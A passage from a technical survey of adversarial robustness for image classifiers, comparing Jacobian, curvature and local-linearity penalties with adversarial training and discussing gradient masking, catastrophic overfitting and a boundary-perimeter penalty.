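The iteration can fail even for norms that have a formula. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, give the example of the matrix $\text{diag}(2,1)$ with the $\ell_2$ norm on inputs and the $\ell_\infty$ norm on outputs. The true norm is 2, but the iteration settles on 1 with probability about 0.295. They instead multiply the matrix by random sign vectors to find the row that is probably longest, then compute that row's length exactly.

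### The theorem and its conditions

Roth and colleagues prove a match between the general operator-norm penalty and the following training problem:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x_i+\Delta)-f(x_i)\big\|_q\Big].$$

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and around each training example the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies inside one linear region. No unit switches on or off anywhere in that ball.
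- The attack maximizes the $\ell_q$ distance between the scores of the original and the changed input. It does not maximize cross-entropy.
- The attack is projected gradient ascent with a step size that goes to infinity, so every step ends on the edge of the ball and the previous position has no influence.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or $\infty$.

Under these conditions, the training problem is the same as minimizing the average of $\ell(y_i,f(x_i))+\lambda\varepsilon\|J(x_i)\|_{p,q}$, with the norm computed by power iteration.

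The proof follows one step of the attack. Suppose the attack has reached $x+\varepsilon v$.

1. No unit has switched, so $f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)$ is exactly $\varepsilon J(x)v$.
2. The gradient of the $\ell_q$ distance with respect to the scores depends only on the direction of $J(x)v$. For $q=2$, it is $J(x)v$ scaled to length 1. This is the vector $u$ from the forward pass of power iteration.
3. The gradient with respect to the input is $J(x)^\top u$, as in the backward pass. The Jacobian at $x+\varepsilon v$ is the same as at $x$, because both points lie in one region.
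4. The attack converts this gradient into the steepest direction $v'$ of $\ell_p$ norm 1, which for $\ell_2$ is the scaled gradient and for $\ell_\infty$ its signs. It adds a multiple of $v'$ and moves back into the ball. As the multiple grows, the result approaches $x+\varepsilon v'$, and $v'$ is what power iteration would also produce.

The attack and power iteration therefore go through the same sequence of vectors if they start from the same direction. At each step, the distance the attack has found is $\varepsilon$ times the current estimate of the operator norm.

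In the terms used for linear models, the two problems have equal objectives, with a penalty weight of $\lambda\varepsilon$ that does not depend on the solution. But the equality holds only for network weights that satisfy the first condition at every training example. For such weights, the gradients also agree if no ball touches the edge of its region, because a small enough change to the weights then switches no unit. If training moves to weights that violate the condition, the objectives can differ, and they are not guaranteed to have the same minimizer.

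If the attack finds the true maximum, the equality follows directly from the definition of the operator norm, for any norms and any step size. In the limit of infinite step size, the attack and power iteration also give the same result when they miss the maximum. On the three-row Jacobian above, an attack that starts near $(1,-1)$ stalls at a distance of 1.41, as power iteration does.

### What "adversarial training" means in the theorem

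The training problem in the theorem differs from adversarial training as defined for linear models. It keeps the loss on the original inputs and adds the distance that an attack can move the scores, whether or not that movement raises the loss. A linear model with one output makes the difference plain, since the whole input space is then a single linear region and the first condition holds at every radius. With squared error and an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the problem in the theorem is

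$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+\lambda\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1 ,$$

which is exactly the lasso. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average of $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1)^2$ instead, and its penalty grows with the residuals. The theorem's penalty is the same for every example in a linear model. It becomes data-dependent in a network only because the Jacobian varies with the input.

NeurIPS reviewers raised related objections in their published reviews of the paper (2020). One doubted that a ball of realistic size, such as 8/255, fits inside one linear region. Another pointed out that practitioners attack cross-entropy or similar losses, and would have preferred a theorem that allows a limited number of units to switch. Roth and colleagues consider such an extension highly non-trivial because the effect of a switch depends on the particular weights and on which other units are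 on.

They answered the first objection with measurements. Within the radius they used for training, about 3% of units switched under adversarial changes and about 1% under random ones. Even with only 3% switching, the ball spans many linear regions, so the exact theorem does not apply at that radius. The remaining claim, that the Jacobian stays nearly constant there, is empirical.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

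Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and WRN-28-10, a much wider network with 28 layers. They chose the penalty weights so that the penalized networks had about the same accuracy on original images as the adversarially trained ones. Any difference in accuracy under attack would then come from the training method and not from a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

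| Training | 7-layer network | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ radius 1.75 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Jacobian penalty, spectral norm | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 82.9% | |
| Jacobian penalty, $\ell_\infty$ inputs and $\ell_2$ scores | 83.0% | |
| Global penalty on each layer | 81.5% | |

They then attacked the networks with ten steps of projected gradient ascent and plotted accuracy against the attack radius. For both architectures, the network with the spectral Jacobian penalty and the $\ell_2$ adversarially trained network had nearly the same curves, far above that of the ordinary network. The global penalty hardly improved accuracy under attack, and it reduced accuracy on original images by 12 points. Running ten rounds of power iteration per training step instead of one did not change its results.

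Several measurements inside the networks support the same picture:

- **Singular values.** At 200 test images and their attacked versions, the singular values of the Jacobian were much smaller after adversarial training or training with the Jacobian penalty. The global penalty left them almost as they were after ordinary training.
- **Direction of attacks.** Adversarial changes pointed mostly along the input directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and less along each further direction. This was true for every trained network, but not for one with random weights. The alignment weakened as the radius grew.
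- **Linearity.** Both robust networks stayed close to their linear approximation up to the training radius, even in adversarial directions, while the ordinary network departed from it quickly.
- **Regions.** Both kinds of robust training enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect around random points far from the data.

The first three measurements use the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, but the theorem is about the Jacobian of the class scores. The last weight matrix can stretch or cancel some directions in the hidden layer's output, so these measurements test the theorem only indirectly.

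Roth and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives, from pure adversarial training to the pure penalty. The transition between them was smooth, which they take as further confirmation that the methods are equivalent. This is weak confirmation, because two different methods that produce equally robust networks could also give a smooth transition.

### How much the experiments prove

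None of the theorem's main conditions held in these experiments. The attacks used cross-entropy and a step size of a fifth of the radius, and units switched on or off inside the ball. The experiments therefore test whether the match holds when those conditions fail, which is more useful to know in practice.

The penalty was also closer to adversarial training than a penalty on the Jacobian at $x$ alone would be. Its settings include a radius of 1.75 or 8/255, which only the second version, $\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2$, uses. If Roth and colleagues trained with that version, as the settings indicate, the network processed inputs perturbed by the full training radius. Units that switch between $x$ and $x+\varepsilon v$ then affect the penalty, as they do in adversarial training. Similarly, the input-gradient penalty becomes one-step adversarial training when its finite-difference step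 equals the radius. The CIFAR-10 results are thus good evidence for penalizing changes in the scores, but weaker evidence for a penalty that uses only derivatives at the original input.

The attack used only ten steps. Roth and colleagues report that their conclusions held with more steps, but they did not use a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack. Adding steps to the same attack cannot reveal that a network looks robust only because its gradients do not help the attack. The matching curves make it unlikely that the penalty fails badly, since the adversarially trained network faced the same attack, but they do not exclude a moderate gap in robustness between the two networks.

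The $\ell_2$ radius is also uncertain, because Roth and colleagues standardized each input image to mean zero and variance one and do not make clear whether the radius of 1.75 applies before or after this step. If an image's pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.75 after standardization corresponds to about 0.44 before it.

The loss of clean accuracy suggests that the radius of 1.75 refers to standardized inputs. If inputs were instead scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ ball of that radius would contain every $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255, so training against it should reduce clean accuracy at least as much. But Finlay and Oberman's network lost 12 points when they trained it at 8/255, while WRN-28-10 lost 4.5 when trained at 1.75. A different architecture or a softer training objective could also explain part of the difference. Anyone reproducing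 the result would need to determine the units first, because a fourfold error in the radius changes the strength of the second version of the penalty 16-fold.

### Is one input gradient too weak?

Roth and colleagues conclude from the alignment of attacks that input-gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training cannot protect well against multi-step attacks. An input gradient corresponds to one backward pass, which generally does not find the direction that the Jacobian stretches most.

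Power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm of the Jacobian when it starts from the input gradient of the loss. For example, let the Jacobian be $\text{diag}(3,1)$ and let the loss be $\log(1+e^{z_2})$, which depends only on the second score $z_2$. The input gradient then points along $(0,1)$. Power iteration started there stays in that direction and gives an estimate of 1, while the spectral norm is 3.

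The conclusion does not follow in this example. Suppose both scores are 0, so the loss is 0.693, and the radius is 0.1. The change $(0.1,\,0)$, along the most-stretched direction, moves the first score by 0.3 but leaves the loss at 0.693. The change $(0,\,0.1)$, which is along the gradient, raises the loss to 0.744, and no other change within the $\ell_2$ radius raises it more. A penalty on the spectral norm would reduce only the factor of 3, which does not affect the loss here, and leave the factor of 1 that the attack uses.

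Several steps do help when the output direction $u$ changes during the attack. In an example with the same Jacobian, the two scores belong to two wrong classes, and the score of the correct class is fixed at 0. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$. The scores start at $-1$ and 0, the $\ell_2$ radius is 1, and every step ends on the edge of the ball.

| Attack step | Change to the input | Loss |
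|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.86 |
| 1 | (0.74, 0.67) | 1.85 |
| 2 | (0.98, 0.19) | 2.22 |
| 3 | (1.00, 0.06) | 2.24 |

Here the attack turns towards the direction the Jacobian stretches most, because the first class becomes the more probable error as its score rises. The original gradient accounts for only part of the damage.

With two classes, $u$ always points towards the wrong class and away from the right one, so the first gradient gives the best direction inside a linear region. With more classes, a single gradient is enough if the radius is too small for $u$ to change direction much. At larger radii, the main weakness of a single gradient may be its size rather than its direction, since $u$ shrinks as the model becomes confident.

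The alignment that Roth and colleagues measured does not distinguish these cases, because a single gradient $J^\top u$ already weights each direction by its singular value. For example, if the Jacobian is $\text{diag}(3,1)$ and $u$ has equal parts of both outputs, the gradient is proportional to $(3,1)$, and its cosine similarity with the most-stretched direction is 0.95. Showing that one gradient is too weak would require comparing its alignment, or the damage it does, with that of a longer attack.

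Roth and colleagues did not train a network with an input-gradient penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez did, and their results fit Roth and colleagues' expectation that such penalties fail against iterative attacks. However, the gradient-penalized Swin-B came close to adversarial training under AutoAttack on ImageNet, so the expectation does not hold in general. Roth and colleagues used ReLU networks, while Swin-B has smooth activations, so where a gradient penalty fails, the kinks of ReLU are a possible cause besides the direction of a single gradient.

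### The Frobenius norm and later comparisons

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian needs less computation than the spectral norm. Its square is the sum of the squared singular values (Roth and colleagues mistakenly call the norm itself the sum of the singular values). For a network with $K$ outputs and a random unit vector $v$ in output space, $K\|J^\top v\|_2^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm and takes one backward pass to compute. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalized this norm and reported higher accuracy on perturbed inputs.

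Roth and colleagues expect the Frobenius penalty, which they did not test, to protect less well than the spectral one, because the largest singular value alone limits the damage from an $\ell_2$ change. On the Jacobian $\text{diag}(3,1)$, a squared Frobenius penalty shrinks both singular values, with gradients in the ratio 3 to 1, while a spectral penalty shrinks only the 3. The two norms are not far apart in a classifier with few classes, because with $K$ classes the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt K$ times the spectral norm, or about 3.2 times for ten classes.

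Johansson and colleagues penalized the operator norm of the Jacobian, but did not compare this with adversarial training. They ran each method five times on three image data sets, including KMNIST (Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing), which both contain small grey images. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 90.20% | 96.61% | 91.10% |
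| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 90.21% | 96.39% | 91.00% |
| Global penalty on each layer | 89.37% | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Weight decay | 89.94% | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| None | 88.59% | 94.36% | 90.35% |

The spectral and Frobenius penalties differ by less than the variation between runs on CIFAR-10, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on KMNIST and FashionMNIST. Johansson and colleagues also tested robustness on KMNIST and FashionMNIST, using attacks with a radius of 32/255. Networks trained with the spectral penalty were consistently the most robust against two gradient-based attacks on KMNIST, but no method was clearly best across all attacks and data sets. The penalty weights had been chosen for performance on unchanged images, so these results do not show how robust each penalty can make a network.

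They also measured how far each image lies from the decision boundary, and found that networks with similar distances could differ in robustness. But they estimated that distance by sampling random points on spheres around the image. Random directions rarely come close to the worst one when an input has hundreds of pixels, so the finding does not undermine the link between robustness and the true distance to the boundary.

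In 2025, Tsyganov and colleagues compared Jacobian penalties on a wide residual network, with a two-step attack at a radius of 2/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, robust accuracy was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty, 20.0% with the spectral penalty and 23.4% with their own penalty. These gains are much smaller than those of Roth and colleagues, and the strength of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. Roth and colleagues gave up 5 to 9 points of accuracy on original images. On CIFAR-100, the networks of Tsyganov and colleagues lost none with the Frobenius or spectral penalty, so those penalties were probably too light to change the network much.

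The norm that worked best in their tests does not match the attack. They write the Jacobian with one row per pixel value, so the longest row belongs to the pixel value with the greatest effect on the scores. In the table of norms above, the length of this row corresponds to an $\ell_1$ limit on the input, but the test attack changed all the pixels at once. The theorem therefore does not explain the advantage of their penalty, which is an empirical finding.

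Neither comparison repeats the main test of Roth and colleagues, in which the penalized and adversarially trained networks have equal accuracy on original images. Until someone runs that test for several Jacobian norms, the small differences between the norms give little reason to choose the spectral norm for a classifier with few classes. The Frobenius penalty is easier to try first, since it needs only one backward pass per example, with a random vector, and no iteration.

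## Checking whether the linear approximation holds in a network

Penalties on the input gradient or the Jacobian use derivatives at the training examples, but an attacker can move an input anywhere within the radius. A penalty can replace adversarial training only if the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout that radius, and a network can lose this property within an epoch of training. Four checks can detect such failures: measuring the deviation from linearity, attacking at several radii, comparing networks at equal accuracy on original images, and looking for hidden vulnerabilities. All four should use held-out images, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that input gradients can shrink on the training images while growing on test images.

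### Deviation from linearity within the radius

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation,

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\Delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\Delta\big| ,$$

where $g$ is the input gradient. The first-order formula $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ differs from the true worst-case loss by at most $\gamma$. They estimated $\gamma$ with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. The check fails if $\gamma$ is not small compared with $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. In the earlier logistic regression example, with a margin of 1 and a largest shift of 2, $\gamma$ is 0.46 and $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ is 0.54, so the formula misses nearly half of the damage.

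The linear approximation can be far less accurate in networks. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, varying the number of attack steps. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was of order 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was of order 10 and robust accuracy was zero. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

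*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) uses gradient alignment, which needs only two gradients per example. It is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an example and at a random point within the radius. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment ignores the size of the gradient, so a high value does not guarantee that the linear approximation is accurate. In logistic regression, for example, every input gradient is a multiple of $\beta$, so alignment is always 1, even where the first-order formula is far too low.

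### Accuracy under attack at several radii

The first-order formula is most accurate at small radii, so a penalty can match adversarial training at 1/255 and do much worse at 8/255. It helps to plot accuracy against attack radius for both the penalized and the adversarially trained network, from zero to well beyond the target radius. If the linear approximation breaks down, the two curves start together and then the penalized network's curve falls below the other.

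A curve that stays too high also indicates a problem. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of half the pixel range is enough to turn every image grey, so no classifier can beat chance at that radius. If a network's measured accuracy is still above chance there, the attack is failing.

The attack has to be strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran AutoAttack with fixed settings on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

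### Comparison at equal accuracy on original images

Robust accuracies are comparable only between networks that do about equally well on original images. The safest approach is to train several networks with each method, varying the penalty weight for one and the adversarial radius for the other, and to plot robust accuracy against accuracy on original images. The penalty fails if its curve lies clearly below that of adversarial training.

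Networks with similar robust accuracy can differ substantially in accuracy on the original images. On ImageNet at radius 16/255, a network that Qin and colleagues trained with a penalty on $\gamma$ had 6.1% accuracy under attack, and an adversarially trained network had 6.3%. On the original images, the penalized network scored 51.2% and the adversarially trained network scored 64.1%.

The result also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks become most robust on test images shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. After that, their robust test error rises while their robust training loss keeps falling, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. Robust test error rose from 43.2% at its lowest to 51.4% at the end of training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from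 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet at 4/255.

They then tried to prevent robust overfitting with ordinary regularization, tuning the strength of each method. The table gives a ResNet-18's error under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | End of training | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
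| Cutout (hiding a random patch of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

No method trained to the end did better than early stopping. Weight penalties were either too weak to prevent overfitting or restricted the network too much. Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, gave a clear improvement. In a linear model, adversarial training often regularizes much like a weight penalty, but in a deep network it can itself overfit, and adding a weight penalty doesn't fix this.

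A fair comparison therefore uses the best checkpoint of each method, chosen on held-out images. In the CIFAR-10 example, comparing a penalized network with the last adversarially trained checkpoint would make the penalty look about 8 points better. TRADES, a well-known method that penalizes the change in a network's outputs under attack, had a reported error of 43.4%, which researchers took as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack by stopping plain adversarial training early.

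### Small gradients that hide a vulnerability

A network can have small input gradients at the data and still misclassify inputs very close by. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though successful attacks exist. This problem is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. The gradient penalty can encourage it, because the input gradient of a very confident classifier is almost zero.

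There are several warning signs:

- **An attack without gradients does better.** Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52%. Their best gradient-based attack reduced it to 32%, while an attack that only queries the class scores reduced it to 20%.
- **Changing the attacker's loss changes the result.** Another network kept 89.5% accuracy when the attack maximized cross-entropy, and none when it used a loss built from differences between class scores. Such differences still have a useful gradient when the cross-entropy is nearly flat.
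- **A longer attack does much better than a short one.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked two versions of a network at radius 4/255. The ordinary version kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack but 0.5% under a seven-step attack. After further training on adversarial examples, it kept 61.0% and 57.2%.
- **The attack's changes look like noise.** Qin and colleagues observed this in a network that they had adversarially trained with two attack steps and that had no robustness.

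A large gap between short and long attacks means that the loss is far from linear, so the first-order formula is unreliable whether or not the gradients are misleading.

### The second-order term and curvature penalties

If the loss bends within the radius, the next term of its expansion describes the bend:

$$\ell(x+\Delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta .$$

$H$ is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of inputs. Its largest eigenvalue $\nu$ is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. For an $\ell_2$ adversary and $\nu\ge0$, the highest value of this approximation is at most

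$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_2+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\nu ,$$

and it reaches this bound if the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature.

In linear regression, the first-order formula omits only the second-order term, $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_2^2$. In the logistic example, adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.85 to 1.24, close to the true worst-case loss of 1.31.

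Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the expansion to estimate how far an input is from being misclassified. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes. Under the quadratic approximation, the distance is at least

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|_2=1$ and $c=1$, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature $\nu$ goes to zero, and is 0.73 at $\nu=1$ and 0.36 at $\nu=10$. It is exact if the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature. The average cosine similarity between these two directions was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, so the bound should be fairly tight for robust networks.

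The bound implies that more curvature means less robustness when losses have the same gradient at the input. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A linear classifier with large weights has no curvature in its scores and can still be easy to attack, as the one for MNIST digits was. Low curvature makes a gradient penalty a good approximation, but robustness also requires a small gradient.

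**The curvature penalty.** Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the largest eigenvalues of $H$. To test whether this reduction causes the robustness, they trained networks without attacked images and added the penalty

$$\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\text{sign}(g)}{\|\text{sign}(g)\|_2}.$$

The curvature regularizer penalizes the change in the gradient over a step of length $h$ in a direction where the curvature is usually high. The step must be finite because the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

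They applied the penalty for 20 epochs to networks that others had already trained. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Network and training | Original images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WRN-28-10, curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

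The penalty is 4 to 7 points behind adversarial training under attack, and on the wide network it is also behind on original images, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results comparable. The robustness it gives is real. The wide network kept 41.1% accuracy under 100 attack steps and 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack later reduced the figures for the two penalized networks to 33.7% and 38.5%. These drops of about 3 points are the same size as the drop for a standard adversarially trained network, from 47.0% to 44.0%. The later attacks therefore exposed no hidden weakness, but the gap to adversarial training remained.

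The scale of $h$ needs care when reproducing the method. They set $h=1.5$ and state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. Since $z$ has length 1, this step would change each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.03, far less than the radius of 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same $h$ would change each value by about 7/255. That is more plausible, since a finite step is meant to measure curvature over the distance an attack covers.

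Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, prove that stochastic gradient descent with a larger constant learning rate tends to reach networks with lower curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proof assumes smooth losses, nearly converged training, and a condition on how the layers' signals change with the learning rate. In their comparison, using an explicit curvature penalty took about four times as long as relying on the learning rate.

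Their goal is to keep explanations of predictions stable under small input changes, rather than to keep the predictions correct. In a comparison of penalties, two methods trained with different learning rates may differ in curvature because of the learning rates alone.

### The local linearity penalty

Qin and colleagues add the deviation from linearity to the training loss directly. They minimize the average of

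$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\Delta_\gamma\cdot g| ,$$

where $\Delta_\gamma$ is the change at which the deviation is largest.

In linear regression, if a change to the input shifts the prediction by $s$, the squared error deviates from its linear approximation by exactly $s^2$, whatever the residual $r$. The two terms are therefore $\gamma=\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ and $|\Delta_\gamma\cdot g|=2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\beta\|_*$. With $\lambda=\mu=1$, the loss is $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$, which is the adversarial training loss. With $\mu=0$ and an $\ell_2$ adversary, it is the ridge regression loss with penalty weight $\lambda\varepsilon^2$.

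Squared error and cross-entropy are curved functions of the outputs, so $\gamma$ can be small only if the outputs barely change. Penalizing $\gamma$ therefore limits changes in the outputs as well as straightening the loss. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this for networks, ignoring the error of a quadratic approximation, and conclude that penalizing $\gamma$ alone can be enough for robustness. On CIFAR-10, this gave 49.4% robust accuracy, compared with 51.1% for both terms. On ImageNet, adding the second term made a larger difference, raising robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

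Finding $\Delta_\gamma$ still requires a search, but two steps were enough for the penalized network to keep 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. With one step it kept only 1.6%. Adversarial training with two steps left the network with 0% accuracy under the same attack.

The comparison uses CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, and every method uses the same wide residual network with a smooth activation function. The weaker attack in the table pushes the image towards whichever wrong class has the highest score. The stronger attack tries every wrong class in turn.

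| Training | Original images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training looks best under the weaker attack but falls behind under the stronger one. A larger network trained with the local linearity penalty reached 52.8% robust accuracy. AutoAttack later gave the same figure, and this was the only one of the 49 models whose reported robustness it did not reduce. In the same evaluation, an adversarially trained network from Rice and colleagues had 53.4% robust accuracy, so the penalty performs about as well as adversarial training with early stopping, although the two networks differ in architecture and training recipe.

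On ImageNet at 4/255, the penalized network had 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. It trained in 7 hours, while adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware. The robust accuracies are weaker evidence because they come from the weaker attack on 1,000 images.

### How single-step training loses its robustness

One-step adversarial training is the coarse finite-difference version of the gradient penalty, so it depends on the linear approximation. It can work for many epochs and then fail within a single epoch, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

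Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same time.

They argue that the one-step attack finds the worst change only if the gradient is nearly constant within the radius. This holds at the start of training because randomly initialized networks have well-aligned gradients. Later, the loss can become so curved that the single step lands on a harmless point. The training loss is then very low, but the network is practically training on unattacked images.

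A network with one convolutional layer and four filters also collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, so tiny input changes switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, individual filters responsible for the collapse could not be identified.

Starting the attack from a random point was a popular remedy, but it only raised the radius at which training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation, because the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. To test this, they removed the random start and reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step without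 a random start.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty equal to one minus the gradient alignment. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One-step with a squared $\ell_2$ gradient penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
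| One-step with the curvature penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| One-step with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8/255 every penalty prevented the collapse. At 16/255 the gradient penalty was unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, while GradAlign varied by less than one point. Limiting the size of the gradient at the training image does not stop its direction from changing nearby. GradAlign made one-step training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation.

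The collapse also depends on the training recipe. Two-step training worked at 8/255 here but left Qin and colleagues' networks with no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that their learning-rate schedule and a different attack optimizer explain the difference. On ImageNet at 4/255, their ResNet-50 did not collapse, but the Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with one-step attacks did.

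Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 to 100 batches to track the collapse. The main drop in robustness took about 75 batches. The directions of the training attack and a multi-step attack had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.79 to 0.32. This order fits the gradient-alignment account. Accuracy on original images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so it gives no warning, and neither does the training loss. Even a three-step attack can mislead, since at one point the network had 86% accuracy against it but failed against a ten-step attack.

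Pan also explains why training does not recover. Moving the weights in a straight line from a running average of their recent values to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow back. The running average kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to this average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops. The training loss includes a penalty on the squared difference between the scores for the original and the attacked image, similar to one version of Roth and colleagues' Jacobian penalty. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed despite this penalty when the weights were not reset, but none collapsed with resets, and those networks reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Anyone who computes such a penalty from a one-step attack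 should therefore run a multi-step attack on held-out images at least once per epoch and keep earlier checkpoints.

### An exact penalty: the length of the decision boundary

For two classes there is a form of adversarial training that equals a penalized problem at every radius, with no linear approximation. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a classifier by the set $A$ of inputs that it assigns to class 1, and they count mistakes instead of using a smooth loss. Their theorem states that

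$$\text{adversarial risk}(A)=\text{ordinary risk}(A)+\varepsilon\,\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where $\varepsilon\,\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is the probability that an example is classified correctly but lies less than $\varepsilon$ from the inputs assigned to the other class. An attack succeeds on exactly two kinds of example: those the classifier already gets wrong and those close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it. Adding their probabilities gives the formula.

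The extra term is the amount of data in a strip along the boundary. Dividing it by the strip's width $\varepsilon$ gives a quantity that behaves like a length, with dense regions counting more. It is "nonlocal" because it depends on the whole strip, not only on the boundary.

In a one-dimensional example, two equally likely classes are Gaussian with variance 1 and means $-1$ and $1$, and the boundary is at 0. The ordinary error is 15.9%. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ the adversarial error is 22.7%, so the strip contains 6.8% of the data and $\text{Per}_\varepsilon$ is 0.272. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\text{Per}_\varepsilon$ approaches 0.242, the density of the data at the boundary.

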